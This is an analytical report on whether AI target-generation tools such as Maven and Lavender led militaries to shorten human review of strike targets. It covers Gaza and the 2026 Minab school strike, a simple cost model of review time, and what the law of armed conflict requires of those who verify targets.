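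More targets would mean more mistakes even if reviewers stayed equally careful. One campaign bombed a mislocated embassy among its 900 targets. At that rate, the 13,000 targets struck in Iran in 38 days would include about 14 comparable errors, or one every two to three days. This estimate is very uncertain because it relies on one event and the two campaigns had different targets. Software is also not the only cause of high strike volume. By Philipps's count, the United States dropped about 112,000 bombs and missiles on the Islamic State between 2014 and 2019, or roughly 60 a day, and much of that campaign preceded Maven.

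Lavender is the best example of a different kind of error. Investigators could trace the Belgrade mistake to one officer's misuse of a map. Lavender reportedly combined many weak signs into a score, and the officers who used it say the army accepted in advance that about one name in ten would be wrong. A reviewer has no particular outdated entry to correct, and an investigator may struggle to explain why the software marked one man and not his neighbour. Commanders reportedly approved the use of Lavender knowing that it would regularly pick the wrong target, whereas those in the earlier cases believed that the strikes they approved were aimed at the right one.

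## Does the search for an operational edge explain why review is cut?

The search for an operational edge explains some of the cuts to review. It fits the approval of outdated targets before the Minab strike fairly well, but the brief checks in Gaza less well, because Israeli commanders had reportedly also decided to accept more mistakes and civilian deaths. American and Chinese documents leave little doubt that both militaries want speed. There is much less evidence that officers cut review to get it, or that the speed was worth having.

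### The argument and its defenders

The argument has four premises:

- Striking before the enemy can react brings a military advantage.
- AI proposes so many more targets that human review becomes the slowest step.
- In a crisis, the cost of delay is obvious at once, while a wrong strike may not come to light for weeks.
- Commanders who fear a faster rival see restraint as a risk.

If all four are true, a commander could cut review without any wish to harm civilians and without an order to do so.

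Soldiers often describe the contest for speed as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, an idea from US Air Force colonel John Boyd. The American broadcaster ABC 17 News gives the usual conclusion that whoever completes the loop fastest has an advantage. Elise Annett, writing for the US National Defense University, expects differences in the quality and speed of decisions to prove decisive. She adds that this emphasis tends to lower the priority of agreement with international norms.

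War on the Rocks supports the claim about the bottleneck, arguing that no military can keep its current model of human oversight and get the full benefit of AI targeting. According to Slashdot's *US Army Says It Could Acquire Targets Faster With 'Advanced AI'*, which relays a 404 Media article on a government audit, the Army identified 55 targets a day with AI during a deployment and thought more advanced tools could raise this to 5,000. If a staff had an hour for each of 55 targets, the same total time would allow about 40 seconds for each of 5,000.

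Kahn and colleagues suggest that the need to decide faster in a crisis could lead officers to hand decisions to software even when they know it introduces errors. They offer this as a reason to expect automation bias among officers, but their experiment did not test it.

The fear of rivals is put most starkly in *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*, an article in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai on the risk of conflict in the AI race between the United States and China. It argues that if one country builds AI into the decision to attack, others must follow or risk defeat. Such use goes further than decision support. Even Arquilla, a strong critic of the air war on Iran, shares some of this fear. He argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that rivals would exploit any country that held back its AI development alone, and therefore wants limits by international agreement.

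### What the American and Chinese militaries say they want

The Pentagon already wanted faster strikes before the current administration took office. The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) lists "fast, precise, and resilient kill chains" among five outcomes that make up "decision advantage". It also places responsible AI at the top of a pyramid that rests on good data, and promises rigorous testing before wide adoption.

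The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the same department, adopted a blunter strategy on January 9, 2026, 50 days before the attack on Iran. In the memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". He told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", without defining alignment, and to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth also wants soldiers to have the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to learn how each one fails.

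Most of this concerns how fast the military adopts software. The obstacles Hegseth names include data sharing, security authorisations, testing, contracts and hiring, and he does not mention target vetting. Many of the published targeting checks are also internal rules, so the board might have the power to waive them, but the memorandum does not direct it to.

Two other passages have a clearer link to targeting. One of the seven priority projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth also orders monthly reports on how quickly all seven projects deploy their tools and complete an operational cycle. In the unclassified text, he asks for measures of usage and "mission impact" but no count of wrong targets or civilian deaths. A project leader who follows these instructions will know whether a tool saved time without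 necessarily learning whether its users made more mistakes.

Chinese military writing shows a similar interest in speed. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) examines 52 articles that Chinese state, party and military outlets published between 2017 and 2020. Their writers expected AI to speed up the whole decision loop, and some thought it would favour whoever struck first. Most wanted people to stay in command, especially of strategy, but expected them to have only limited control of machines in tactical fighting. Some also worried that AI would be worse at telling civilians from soldiers.

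Later procurement records suggest that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, has tried to buy such tools. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related products from 2023 and 2024. They found requests for decision-support systems, including some for targeting, and a general wish for faster decisions and more precise strikes. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. The records don't show what the PLA received or how its officers would check the output.

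Probasco and her co-authors also report that the Chinese military sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps, a motive that has little to do with speed. A military that distrusts its officers' judgment may rely on software even when the officers have time to review the software's advice. Pollpeter and Kerrigan had found no article making that argument, so the idea may be recent or appear mainly in other kinds of documents.

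The Pentagon's 2023 strategy cites the stated intention of China and other competitors to use AI for military advantage. CSET, a Georgetown research group, studied 59 Chinese journal articles and found that many Chinese defence experts saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States and worried that their own military was still behind.

All these documents are good evidence that military leaders value speed. None of them tells officers to check targets less carefully, and the 2023 strategy promised decisions that would be both faster and better informed.

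### An illustrative model of review time

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how haste shortens review and why a short review alone doesn't prove that haste was the cause.

Suppose a share *f* of the proposed targets is wrong. Each strike on a wrong target costs *L*, and each minute of delay costs *c*, in the same units. A wrong target survives *t* minutes of review with probability e^(−*t*/τ), where a larger τ means that reviewers find mistakes more slowly. With τ at 10 minutes, about 37% of the mistakes remain after 10 minutes and 14% after 20. The expected cost per target is:

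cost = *f* × *L* × e^(−*t*/τ) + *c* × *t*

A longer review prevents more mistakes but causes more delay. The total cost is lowest at the point where another minute would cost as much as it saves:

*t* = τ × ln(*f* × *L* / (*c* × τ))

If *f* × *L* is no greater than *c* × τ, skipping review minimizes the total loss. The table uses τ = 10 and *f* = 0.1, so 100 of every 1,000 proposed targets are wrong.

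| Situation | *L* | *c* | Cheapest review time | Wrong targets left per 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1 | 23 minutes | 10 |
| Delay costs four times as much | 1,000 | 4 | 9 minutes | 40 |
| A mistake counts for a quarter as much | 250 | 1 | 9 minutes | 40 |
| Delay costs ten times as much | 1,000 | 10 | None | 100 |

A commander who faces four times the urgency chooses the same review time as one who cares a quarter as much about hitting the wrong people. An outsider who knew only that review took nine minutes could not tell which of these reasons explained it. So even if the 20-second figure from Gaza were typical, it would not by itself show that officers lacked time.

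Other evidence can distinguish between the two explanations. If urgency is the cause, reviews should be quick for a moving launcher but longer for a building, and they should get longer when the campaign slows. If commanders have become less concerned about civilians, reviews should be short even for targets that can wait, and the number of civilian deaths they accept should also rise.

Trust in the software has a similar effect. If the commander believes that only 1% of the list is wrong, the optimal review time at the original values of *L* and *c* is zero. If 10% is in fact wrong, all 100 mistakes per 1,000 entries get through. The commander may skip review only because of being misinformed, not out of hurry or indifference, which is one reason a test that overstates a system's precision can do so much damage.

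Poor information can also make review look pointless. Reviewers who see only the data the software used may take far longer to find a mistake. If τ rises to 100 minutes and everything else stays at its starting value, the optimal review time again falls to zero. Even if those reviewers had to spend 23 minutes on each target, they would still miss about 79 of the 100 mistakes.

The model assumes that harm does not vary from one wrong strike to another or from one minute of delay to the next, which would not be true in any real campaign. It also assumes that commanders weigh these harms, but some may follow habit or feel obliged to check a target however long it takes.

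### Who set the pace?

The strongest objection to blaming a crisis for cuts to review is that governments created much of the time pressure themselves. The United States chose when to attack Iran, so its leaders can't blame the enemy for the shortage of time.

Planners can reply that a surprise assault needed the deadline, and that the officers working to it could not change it. This reply has some force, but it implies that the political leaders and senior commanders who chose the opening assault were the ones seeking the advantage, while the officers below them mainly had to meet a timetable. An inquiry that looks only at the officers who approved each target would then miss the decision that left them short of time.

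Arquilla thinks the simplest explanation for the school strike, and for others like it, is the US Air Force's lasting "obsession with high operating tempo", and he cites a goal of hitting 1,000 targets an hour. According to Probasco, the Army's version of this goal also counted decisions not to strike. The ambition dates from peacetime exercises, so it was not a response to a crisis. However, Arquilla's explanation is an informed opinion, and he does not compare fast campaigns with slow ones.

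Another objection is that permissive rules explain more than haste does. According to Military Times, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told the congressional hearing in September 2026 that if commanders accept a certain level of civilian harm, the machine works within limits that people set. The Gaza accounts fit this view well, because commanders there reportedly raised the limits on civilian deaths and let officers skip checks that were not urgent.

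Some of those rules, such as a fixed limit on civilian deaths, may also have saved time, which would support the operational-edge argument. But commanders who wanted only speed had less reason to set that limit as high as 15 or 20 deaths for one junior fighter. In Gaza, lower concern for civilian lives seems at least as important as haste. Haste is a stronger explanation for Minab if commanders approved old targets to save time, as CNN's sources said.

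Extreme urgency doesn't always lead a commander to shoot, as a story told at the hearing shows. In 2004, the American squad leader Nick Ellison met two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk, Iraq. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were a bridegroom's brothers, firing to celebrate the wedding. Ellison had seconds to decide, and waiting could have got his own men killed. One anecdote proves little about armies, but a commander's aversion to killing the wrong person can evidently outweigh even a grave danger from delay.

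### What becomes of the time that software saves?

If software prepares a target list in minutes instead of hours, reviewers ought to have more time to check it. Task & Purpose reports that retired General Joseph Votel supports using AI to help select targets because it can search large amounts of data much faster than people. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. On this view, people can use AI to gather data faster without rushing their decisions.

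Software can also do some of the checking. Feldstein told the hearing that AI can verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. A program that compared old and new pictures of Minab might have detected the school's fence and football pitch and flagged the site for a person to recheck.

Whether reviewers gain any time depends on how many extra targets commanders accept. In the model, reviewing 1,000 targets for 23 minutes each takes about 384 hours, or a ten-hour day for 38 people. If the list grows to 5,000 and the staff stays the same, each target gets less than five minutes. About 315 wrong targets pass review, compared with 10 before. The list is five times as long but contains more than 30 times as many undetected mistakes, because there are more targets to check and each check is weaker.

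If commanders instead kept the list at 1,000 and used the time saved elsewhere to double the length of each review, only about one wrong target would get through review. The software is the same in both cases, so the claim that AI makes review the bottleneck doesn't fully explain why review is cut. Commanders also have to prefer more targets to better checks, or fail to hire enough reviewers.

Commanders have some reason to prefer more targets, because they can report a strike in a briefing the same day but have nothing to report when they prevent a mistake. The Department of War's measures of speed and usage may strengthen that preference. War on the Rocks adds that questioning the software's reasoning can use up the time the software saved, and warns that the software may have discarded some options before a commander sees any.

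### What a wrong strike can cost

Commanders seeking an advantage also have an interest in avoiding mistakes, because a mistaken strike can set back the campaign. It may anger an ally, end peace talks or persuade local people to stop passing on information. Even a lawful and accurate strike can have these effects. According to War on the Rocks, British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser consider whether they should.

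A War on the Rocks article describes a hypothetical commander who is responsible for scores of allied deaths and is staying in a compound near a major cultural site. A strike would be lawful, but he is in secret contact with a faction exploring a ceasefire. He is about to leave for an unknown destination. Attacking now would almost certainly end the talks, while waiting may mean losing him. Faster software would find him sooner, but it would not settle whether his death was worth more than the ceasefire.

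A recent near miss shows how serious the consequences could be. According to Toyo Keizai's account of a September 18 CNN report, American forces received intelligence in spring 2026 that a Chinese ship in Middle Eastern waters was secretly carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Armed troops were already flying out to board it when, minutes before the operation, officials still looking for corroboration discovered that a language model had invented the finding. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used the model, which apparently combined secret signals intelligence with material from the internet. One person involved told CNN that the boarding could have started a war with China. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* also mentions the incident and says the parts were supposedly bound for Iran.

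Officials kept checking after the aircraft had taken off, which suggests that urgency does not always prevent review. However, this was a boarding rather than an air strike, and the public account comes from unnamed people. The officials' care fits the model, since the consequences of a mistake involving a nuclear power's ship were plainly enormous. A building on a list of a thousand Iranian sites may not have seemed to carry a comparable risk. The episode is also limited reassurance, because the discovery might have been useless if it had come a few minutes later.

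The best reply for the operational-edge argument is that the officer who saves time seldom suffers all the harm from a mistake. Much of it falls on diplomats, later commanders and above all the victims' families. Suppose a mistake causes a loss of 1,000, but the officer counts only 250. The officer then reviews each target for nine minutes, and the true total loss per target is about 49. Reviewing for 23 minutes would reduce it to 33. A review that looks efficient to the officer is therefore wasteful for the country as a whole.

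War on the Rocks disagrees about the commander's incentives, arguing that a bad decision puts the commander's career, and potentially their freedom, at risk. The American record only partly supports this. The military disciplined 16 people after the 2015 attack on the Kunduz hospital, but the official review of the 2021 Kabul strike found that nobody had broken the law. An officer who knows both cases could reasonably expect the personal consequences of a mistake to be uncertain and slow to arrive.

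### Does a faster rival leave no choice?

The reasoning about rivals resembles that of an arms race in which each side cuts safeguards because it expects the other to do the same. An invented example illustrates this, with higher numbers meaning a greater benefit to one country.

| | Rival reviews fully | Rival cuts review |
|---|---:|---:|
| Country reviews fully | 3 | 1 |
| Country cuts review | 4 | 2 |

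The country gains one point by cutting review, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both cut review and each gets 2 points instead of the 3 it would have had if both had reviewed fully. A promise to keep reviewing would be hard to trust, because satellites can count missile launchers but can't show how long a foreign lawyer spends on a target file.

The trap exists only if a country gains by cutting review. If wrong strikes make the country lose another two points whenever it cuts review, its results in the bottom row fall to 2 and 0, and full review is the better choice whatever the rival does. So the disagreement is largely about how much wrong strikes harm the country that cuts review, and pointing to an arms race does not settle it. War on the Rocks takes roughly this position when it describes the competitive argument as "not necessarily wrong, but it is incomplete".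 It describes restraint as an advantage in itself because it helps to hold alliances together and keep public support for a war.

A country can also adopt software hastily without rushing each strike. India may be an example of hasty adoption. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* reports that India deployed an AI air-defence system called Akashteer in 2024 before it had fully settled the procedures for using it. This brought a short-term advantage, but military doctrine did not keep up. Users of such a system could still take as long over a decision as the threat allows, but they could not rely on checks that had yet to be written.

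Fear of a faster rival also does not explain the cases of weakened review well. Hamas was far less able to find and bomb targets than Israel, as was al-Shabaab in Somalia compared with the United States, so neither group could have won a race to process targets. Iran was a more capable opponent. It had missiles that could hit American bases, and Homeland Security Newswire mentions reports that it used commercial AI models to find and target those bases. But the reports on Minab describe a wish to strike before Iran could respond, and do not suggest that Iran reviewed targets faster.

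Fear of China could still affect review indirectly, because an army that buys software and trains its staff for a war with China will use the same software and training in a war with someone else. This is plausible because the "race" in the Department of War's strategy covers the whole department. Showing that it happened at Minab would require evidence that officers used habits or rules designed for a faster enemy, and no public account of the inquiry mentions any.

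### Has faster targeting changed the outcome of a war?

Arquilla thinks the AI-aided strikes on Iran in 2026 "clearly failed to cow Tehran into submission", as earlier bombing campaigns had failed elsewhere. American aircraft devastated North Korean cities, but the war ended in a draw. The United States lost the Vietnam War despite dropping more bombs on North Vietnam than fell on Nazi Germany. He accepts that the 1999 campaign against Serbia contributed to its withdrawal from Kosovo, though it did little damage to hidden Serbian forces.

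These examples are better evidence about bombing than about speed. Most of the campaigns came before AI targeting, and they failed or succeeded for many reasons. A slower campaign against Iran might have achieved less, or the same result with fewer civilian deaths. Comparing similar operations with different amounts of review would be more informative, but such comparisons are rarely possible.

An older attempt to automate targeting, during the Vietnam War, is more relevant to the question. American forces scattered sensors in the jungles of Laos and used computers to process the signals, hoping to find and cut North Vietnamese supply routes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges this expensive project mildly successful at best and says the enemy easily deceived it. It adds that by the end of the Cold War there was no conclusive evidence that systematic targeting had concrete effects on enemies,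 although NATO built its plans around the idea. *Obstructive Warfare* similarly argues that neither air attacks nor a clear view of the battlefield can alone overcome the difficulties of land war.

The evidence is stronger for a smaller claim, that speed helps in particular fights. A Ukrainian battery that fires before a Russian howitzer moves may save the soldiers the howitzer was shelling. Arquilla credits Ukraine's AI-assisted drones with helping to hold back a larger Russian army, and describes a 2019 war game at Fort Benning, Georgia, in which a small force with AI-run surveillance beat a much larger one. But those drones use AI to complete an attack after a person has chosen the target, and the war game tested surveillance. Neither example shows that an army gains by checking a target list less carefully. West Point's Modern War Institute treats it as an open question whether AI can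 make the Army's targeting faster, more reliable and more effective while keeping people accountable.

The search for an operational edge can explain why commanders cut review even if the edge never appears, because commanders act on what they expect. Homeland Security Newswire says AI decision-support systems are spreading rapidly because militaries believe they work. But a shorter review is justified only if striking earlier brings a real gain that outweighs the mistakes a longer review would have caught. That is easier to show when the target is a launcher about to fire than when it is a building that will still be there tomorrow.

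## What does the law of armed conflict require of those who review a target?

Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. This duty applies whether a person or a program proposed the target. The law sets no minimum time for the check. Urgency can justify a shorter one, but much less so when the attack could wait or when the attacker chose the deadline.

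### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Most of the written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives, such as enemy fighters and weapons depots. Attackers may not target civilian objects, such as homes and schools, or civilians, unless those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting.

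Under the proportionality rule, an attack on a genuine military target is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The treaty gives no ratio, so a fixed limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths, as reported in Gaza, can't replace a judgment about the particular strike. If the target is misidentified, planners weigh civilian harm against a military advantage that doesn't exist.

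Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take precautions. They must take constant care to spare civilians, verify their targets, and choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

If doubt remains after the check, the reviewer must treat a person as a civilian (Article 50) and presume that a school or a house is not in military use (Article 52). Lack of time may therefore excuse an officer from looking further, but it does not permit a strike on a target that is still in doubt.

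### Which rules bind the United States and Israel?

Neither country has ratified the treaty, but customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as law, still binds both. Lawfare reports that the United States accepts both the general duty to take precautions and the verification duty as customary law. Wolf thinks the verification duty is probably customary law in wars between states and in wars against armed groups, which would cover Iran and Gaza. Human Rights Watch (2026) applies it to the war in Iran.

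According to a Just Security article, an earlier, 1,236-page edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual did not discuss the verification rule. The same article criticises an inquiry into a coalition strike for finding that the staff had given "their full effort" to reducing risk. Sincere effort is not the legal test, because a reviewer can work hard and still omit a feasible check.

The Manual's rule on schools is closer to the treaty. As quoted by Lawfare, it treats a school as a civilian object "unless the available information evaluated in good faith indicates" otherwise. How this rule applies to Minab depends largely on what counts as "available". An officer who looked only at the database had information that the building was military, but the military also had an analyst's note from 2019 and could obtain recent images. The duty to verify would mean little if "available" covered only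 the information already in front of the officer.

### How much checking is "feasible"?

Article 57 does not define "feasible". Wolf notes that states discussed the word at length while drafting the treaty, and that lawyers usually take it to mean "practicable or practically possible", allowing for humanitarian and military considerations. In his view, a check is feasible, and therefore compulsory, when the harm to civilians it would prevent outweighs its military disadvantages. These may be delay, a need for extra staff, danger to the attacker's own troops or a greater chance that the target escapes.

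What the law requires depends partly on how many mistakes the list contains. Wolf compares a system that is wrong about two people in ten with one that is wrong about one in a hundred. If a slower method halved the errors in a list of 1,000 people, it would remove 100 wrong names in the first case and five in the second. The law could therefore require the delay for the first list but not for the second. A commander who has never measured the error rate cannot make this comparison, so Wolf treats measuring it as the first precaution.

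His test doesn't specify how to weigh an hour's delay against a civilian's life, so two honest officers could disagree about the result. But it does rule out some reasoning. A commander who gives civilian deaths a quarter of their real weight because they harm someone else's country misapplies the test, even if the arithmetic is correct.

Software can make more checks compulsory by reducing the time and effort they take. If a program can compare old and new satellite images of a thousand buildings overnight, it is hard to argue that the comparison is impracticable.

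Wolf's test counts processing fewer targets with the same staff as a military disadvantage, which could let an army excuse brief checks by making its target list longer. The test works better if it counts the extra targets only for what attacking them would achieve. Israeli officers reportedly said that junior militants did not justify the effort of a full check, but if a junior militant matters so little, the army also loses little by leaving him alone until someone has time for one.

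### Does a deadline still excuse haste if the attacker chose it?

The law does not require as much information for a strike on a dynamic target, such as a launcher about to fire, as for a planned strike, because the people the launcher is aimed at may die if the attacker waits. Lack of time is a much weaker excuse when the target is a building on a list prepared before the campaign.

The harder case is a prepared target list with a deadline set by the attacker, which the treaty does not directly address. Planners can point to the value of surprise. They can also argue that these rules govern how a state fights and do not require it to postpone a war until it has corrected its databases.

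The opposing argument starts from the wording of Article 57, which applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Setting the timetable is part of planning, so the people who set it must consider how much verification it will allow. Otherwise an attacker could escape the duty to verify targets by demanding 1,000 of them by the next morning.

The second argument is more convincing, because checking a doubtful building seldom means delaying the whole operation. A commander with 1,000 targets, ten of which have suspiciously old records, could attack the other 990 on schedule. The relevant military disadvantage is then that of striking those ten a day later. It could be large for a headquarters directing missile fire, whose staff might leave, but would usually be small for a warehouse. If several hundred records were old, delaying all those strikes would be a much greater disadvantage,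 and the commander would have a better case for ranking the targets by risk and checking some only quickly.

### A person marked by a score

Wolf divides verification into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. He argues that the duty to take feasible precautions covers every stage, since carelessness at one can undo good work at another. In his example, lawyers carefully establish that a factory is a lawful target, but commanders order pilots to fly so high that they bomb a similar factory by mistake.

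When software like Lavender marks a man in Gaza, legal qualification is the decision that people like him are lawful targets. Commanders may make that decision for a whole group, such as members of Hamas's military wing. Wolf sees no sign that Lavender had a substantial role in that decision. If the group is defined too broadly and includes police or rescue workers who do not fight, better software will not correct the error, because officers will correctly confirm that the man belongs to a group they had no right to attack.

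At the classification stage, the army decides whether this man belongs to the group. Wolf would apply the duty to the final approval and to earlier choices about whether to use software, which characteristics it should look for and what score is enough. If a slower human method made fewer mistakes than the software, the army would have to consider using it, though Wolf does not assume that people make fewer mistakes. If a system had an extremely high error rate and reviewers did not correct its errors, using it might amount to an indiscriminate attack.

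A list's average error rate is not enough to decide whether one man on it may be attacked. Suppose 90% of the people on a list of 1,000 are fighters. Among the 100 with the lowest scores, the figure might be only 60%, while it is about 93% among the other 900. An officer who cites the 90% average for a man just above the threshold for inclusion greatly understates the doubt about him. The treaty gives no percentage at which doubt becomes acceptable, and some uncertainty will always remain, but it is hard to see how a 40% chance that the man is a civilian would not count as doubt.

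The last stage, establishing that the man in the house is the man on the list, adds another chance of error. If the man on the list is 90% likely to be a fighter, and the software is right 90% of the time when it reports him at home, the chance that he is both a fighter and at home is only 81%, assuming the two kinds of error are unrelated. In *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, Andersin (2025) makes a similar point about facial recognition, which gives only a probability that two faces match.

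Wolf also comments on the reported practice of attacking men at home, which he thinks would appear to maximise harm to others. Even if the men are identified with perfect accuracy, the choice of place raises a question under the separate duty to minimise civilian harm.

### Where legal writers disagree about the human check

Writers on this subject broadly agree that attackers must verify targets proposed by software, but differ mainly on which part of the process deserves the most attention. Wolf cites Michael Schmitt, as well as Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey, among those who have stressed the duty to take precautions.

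Wolf groups Bo and Dorsey with writers who concentrate on the human operator's time, knowledge and biases. Andersin also emphasizes people, and wants commanders to understand the software better and take enough time to verify its recommendations. But she thinks facial recognition can improve identification and help an army obey the law, depending on the conditions of use. Wolf accepts that the operator is central, but argues that writers who focus on the operator have neglected decisions made before the operator sees a name.

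These positions lead to different remedies, such as more time for the operator or a stricter threshold score. Wolf also separates two kinds of human check. In a "human plausibility test", the operator looks at some of the software's own data and judges whether the result seems right, though Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace the software's full reasoning in the time a military operation usually allows. In the other kind, the operator checks something the software has not considered.

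The reported check that a target was male did that, and it shows that an additional check can be almost useless. Suppose a list of 1,000 names includes 100 people wrongly marked as fighters, 20 of them women. The check removes the 20 women but leaves the 80 men who were wrongly marked, so the share of fighters on the list rises only from 90% to about 92%. A check against a register of rescue workers might catch some of those men.

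According to Wolf, Israel argues instead that lawyers should look at the whole targeting process, in which staff verify a target as they would without AI. That is a good argument if the later verification is independent, because analysts would then catch many of the software's errors. But if officers usually accept the recommendation, the error rate of the strikes is close to that of the software. The legal dispute about Lavender therefore depends largely on what analysts did, which is disputed.

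Investigators cannot establish those facts from damage on the ground alone. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, points out that a rocket attack that destroys civilian housing is not always indiscriminate. Investigators also need to know what the attacker knew and what else it could have checked.

### What the UN mission found about Minab

The UN fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts appointed by the Human Rights Council, published its findings on September 17, 2026. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. The Times of Israel's *US strike that hit Iran school was ‘indiscriminate,’ likely a war crime* reports that the mission drew on interviews with 73 people, satellite imagery, photographs, videos and expert advice. The mission is not a court, and "reasonable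 grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, but prosecutors could use its findings.

According to MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians*, the experts attributed the strike to the United States partly because only it had Tomahawk missiles in this war. They also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, citing survivors who said missiles had struck it twice. This ruled out a stray missile and incidental damage from the attack on the naval base next door.

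The experts noted that the school had murals on its outer walls, signs and play areas, all publicly visible before the strike. They found no information that anyone was using it for military purposes. In their view, the failure to update the database and confirm that the building was military "went beyond mere negligence". They concluded that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly.

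Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike* reaches a similar view on feasibility, arguing that if journalists could identify the school from open sources, military staff probably could have too. Assuming Maven was involved, it places the failure at the classification stage, using Wolf's stages. Hindsight made the journalists' task easier, but the command could have postponed striking the building.

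The mission's conclusion about recklessness is harder to support publicly than its conclusion about poor verification. A commander can know that a record is old without knowing that the building may be a school. CNN's report that commanders approved targets despite warnings about old intelligence would help support the finding of recklessness, if it is correct. The law professor Gabor Rona writes in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) that the mission "could have said more to make a convincing case".

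The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission said the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and failed to verify it adequately. Such intelligence would give planners a better reason to hurry, since the commander might leave at any moment. The claim needs confirmation, because The Times of Israel's longer account does not include it and it differs from the officials' account of a routine target with an old label.

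The mission also found that an American strike on a sports centre in Lamerd the same day was a war crime. In that case, the problem was the choice of weapon, which the experts considered too imprecise for the area, whatever the intended target. US Central Command denies striking Lamerd.

The US government rejected the report without answering its reasoning on verification. The Pentagon declined to comment on an outside organisation's report and said its own investigation was continuing. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* quotes a White House spokesperson saying that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. President Trump had said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose, which addresses an accusation of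 deliberate killing rather than the mission's accusation of recklessness.

### Who is responsible when each reviewer relied on the last?

At Minab, an analyst may have trusted the database, a lawyer may have trusted the analyst, and a commander may have trusted them both. Each could say that verification was someone else's job, but the law only partly allows this. Boothby (2026) argues in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that everyone involved in an attack must take care throughout. However, a commander cannot repeat every analyst's work, and it is reasonable to rely on a colleague's check until there is a reason to doubt it.

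A warning that the intelligence is out of date is such a reason. A lawyer who saw a complete file with no warning has a fairly good defence, but an officer who saw the warning and approved the target anyway has a much weaker one. A senior commander who set a deadline knowing that staff could not finish updating the records may bear more responsibility than either, even if the commander never opened the file on the school.

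Lawyers have several ways to assign responsibility, and each requires something different.

| Form of responsibility | What an accuser must show |
|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state's forces broke a rule of the law of armed conflict |
| War crime of attacking civilians or civilian objects | The attacker intended to hit them and had the required knowledge |
| War crime as the UN mission described it | The attacker knew of a substantial risk and acted recklessly |
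| Command responsibility | Subordinates committed a crime, and the commander knew or should have known but did not prevent or punish it |
| Neglect of duty under US military law | The person had a legal duty and culpably neglected it |

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, stresses that many violations of the law of armed conflict are not war crimes. Boothby likewise thinks the attack on the school appears to have broken the treaty's ban on attacking civilians and civilian objects. In his view, it would be the war crime of attacking them only if the attackers had the necessary intent and knowledge. He and the UN mission discuss different crimes, so they do not necessarily contradict each other.

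They would disagree more sharply over whether "indiscriminate" is the right word. Human Rights Watch explains that the term includes attacks not directed at a specific military objective. The missiles hit the building that someone had chosen, and that person may have sincerely believed it was a military objective. By the mission's reasoning, that belief is no defence if the attacker recklessly failed to confirm it.

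When targeting work is divided among several people, individual guilt is hard to prove. One person may know that a record is old, another that a school has opened nearby, and a third that the target is due for attack. Prosecutors cannot simply attribute all of this knowledge to one officer. The mission's central sentence on recklessness avoids this difficulty by describing what "the US" was aware of. That is enough to accuse a state, but convicting a person would require proof of what that person knew.

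The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes commanders responsible for crimes committed by forces under their control. This command responsibility may not apply if no subordinate had the state of mind that the crime requires, because there may then be no crime to answer for. Prosecutors would have to examine the commander's own decisions, such as approving the target or ordering staff to ignore warnings. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, Marta Bo treats whether a mistake rules out criminal responsibility for commanders as central to the debate about targeting, and thinks the answer depends heavily on the details. In any case, the United States has not joined the court.

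Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab revisited* (2026) suggests that charging individuals with neglect of duty under Article 92 of the US military code is a more realistic way to hold them to account. A prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school, so the charge fits a failure of review better than deliberate murder does. However, the military would be judging its own officers and might single out the most junior person who missed something.

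The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, as quoted by Wolf, said that a commander must "set up an effective intelligence gathering system" and direct forces to use the available technical means to identify targets properly. A commander who knows that database entries are often out of date can hardly meet that duty by having more people check the same entries.

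## What could keep review intact when time is short?

The safeguards most likely to work under a deadline stop a strike by default and bring in information from outside the target file. A warning is weaker, because a commander can read it and approve the target anyway, as CNN's sources say happened before the strike at Minab. Nobody appears to have published a trial of these safeguards with a working targeting staff, so the evidence for them comes from past failures and experiments in other fields.

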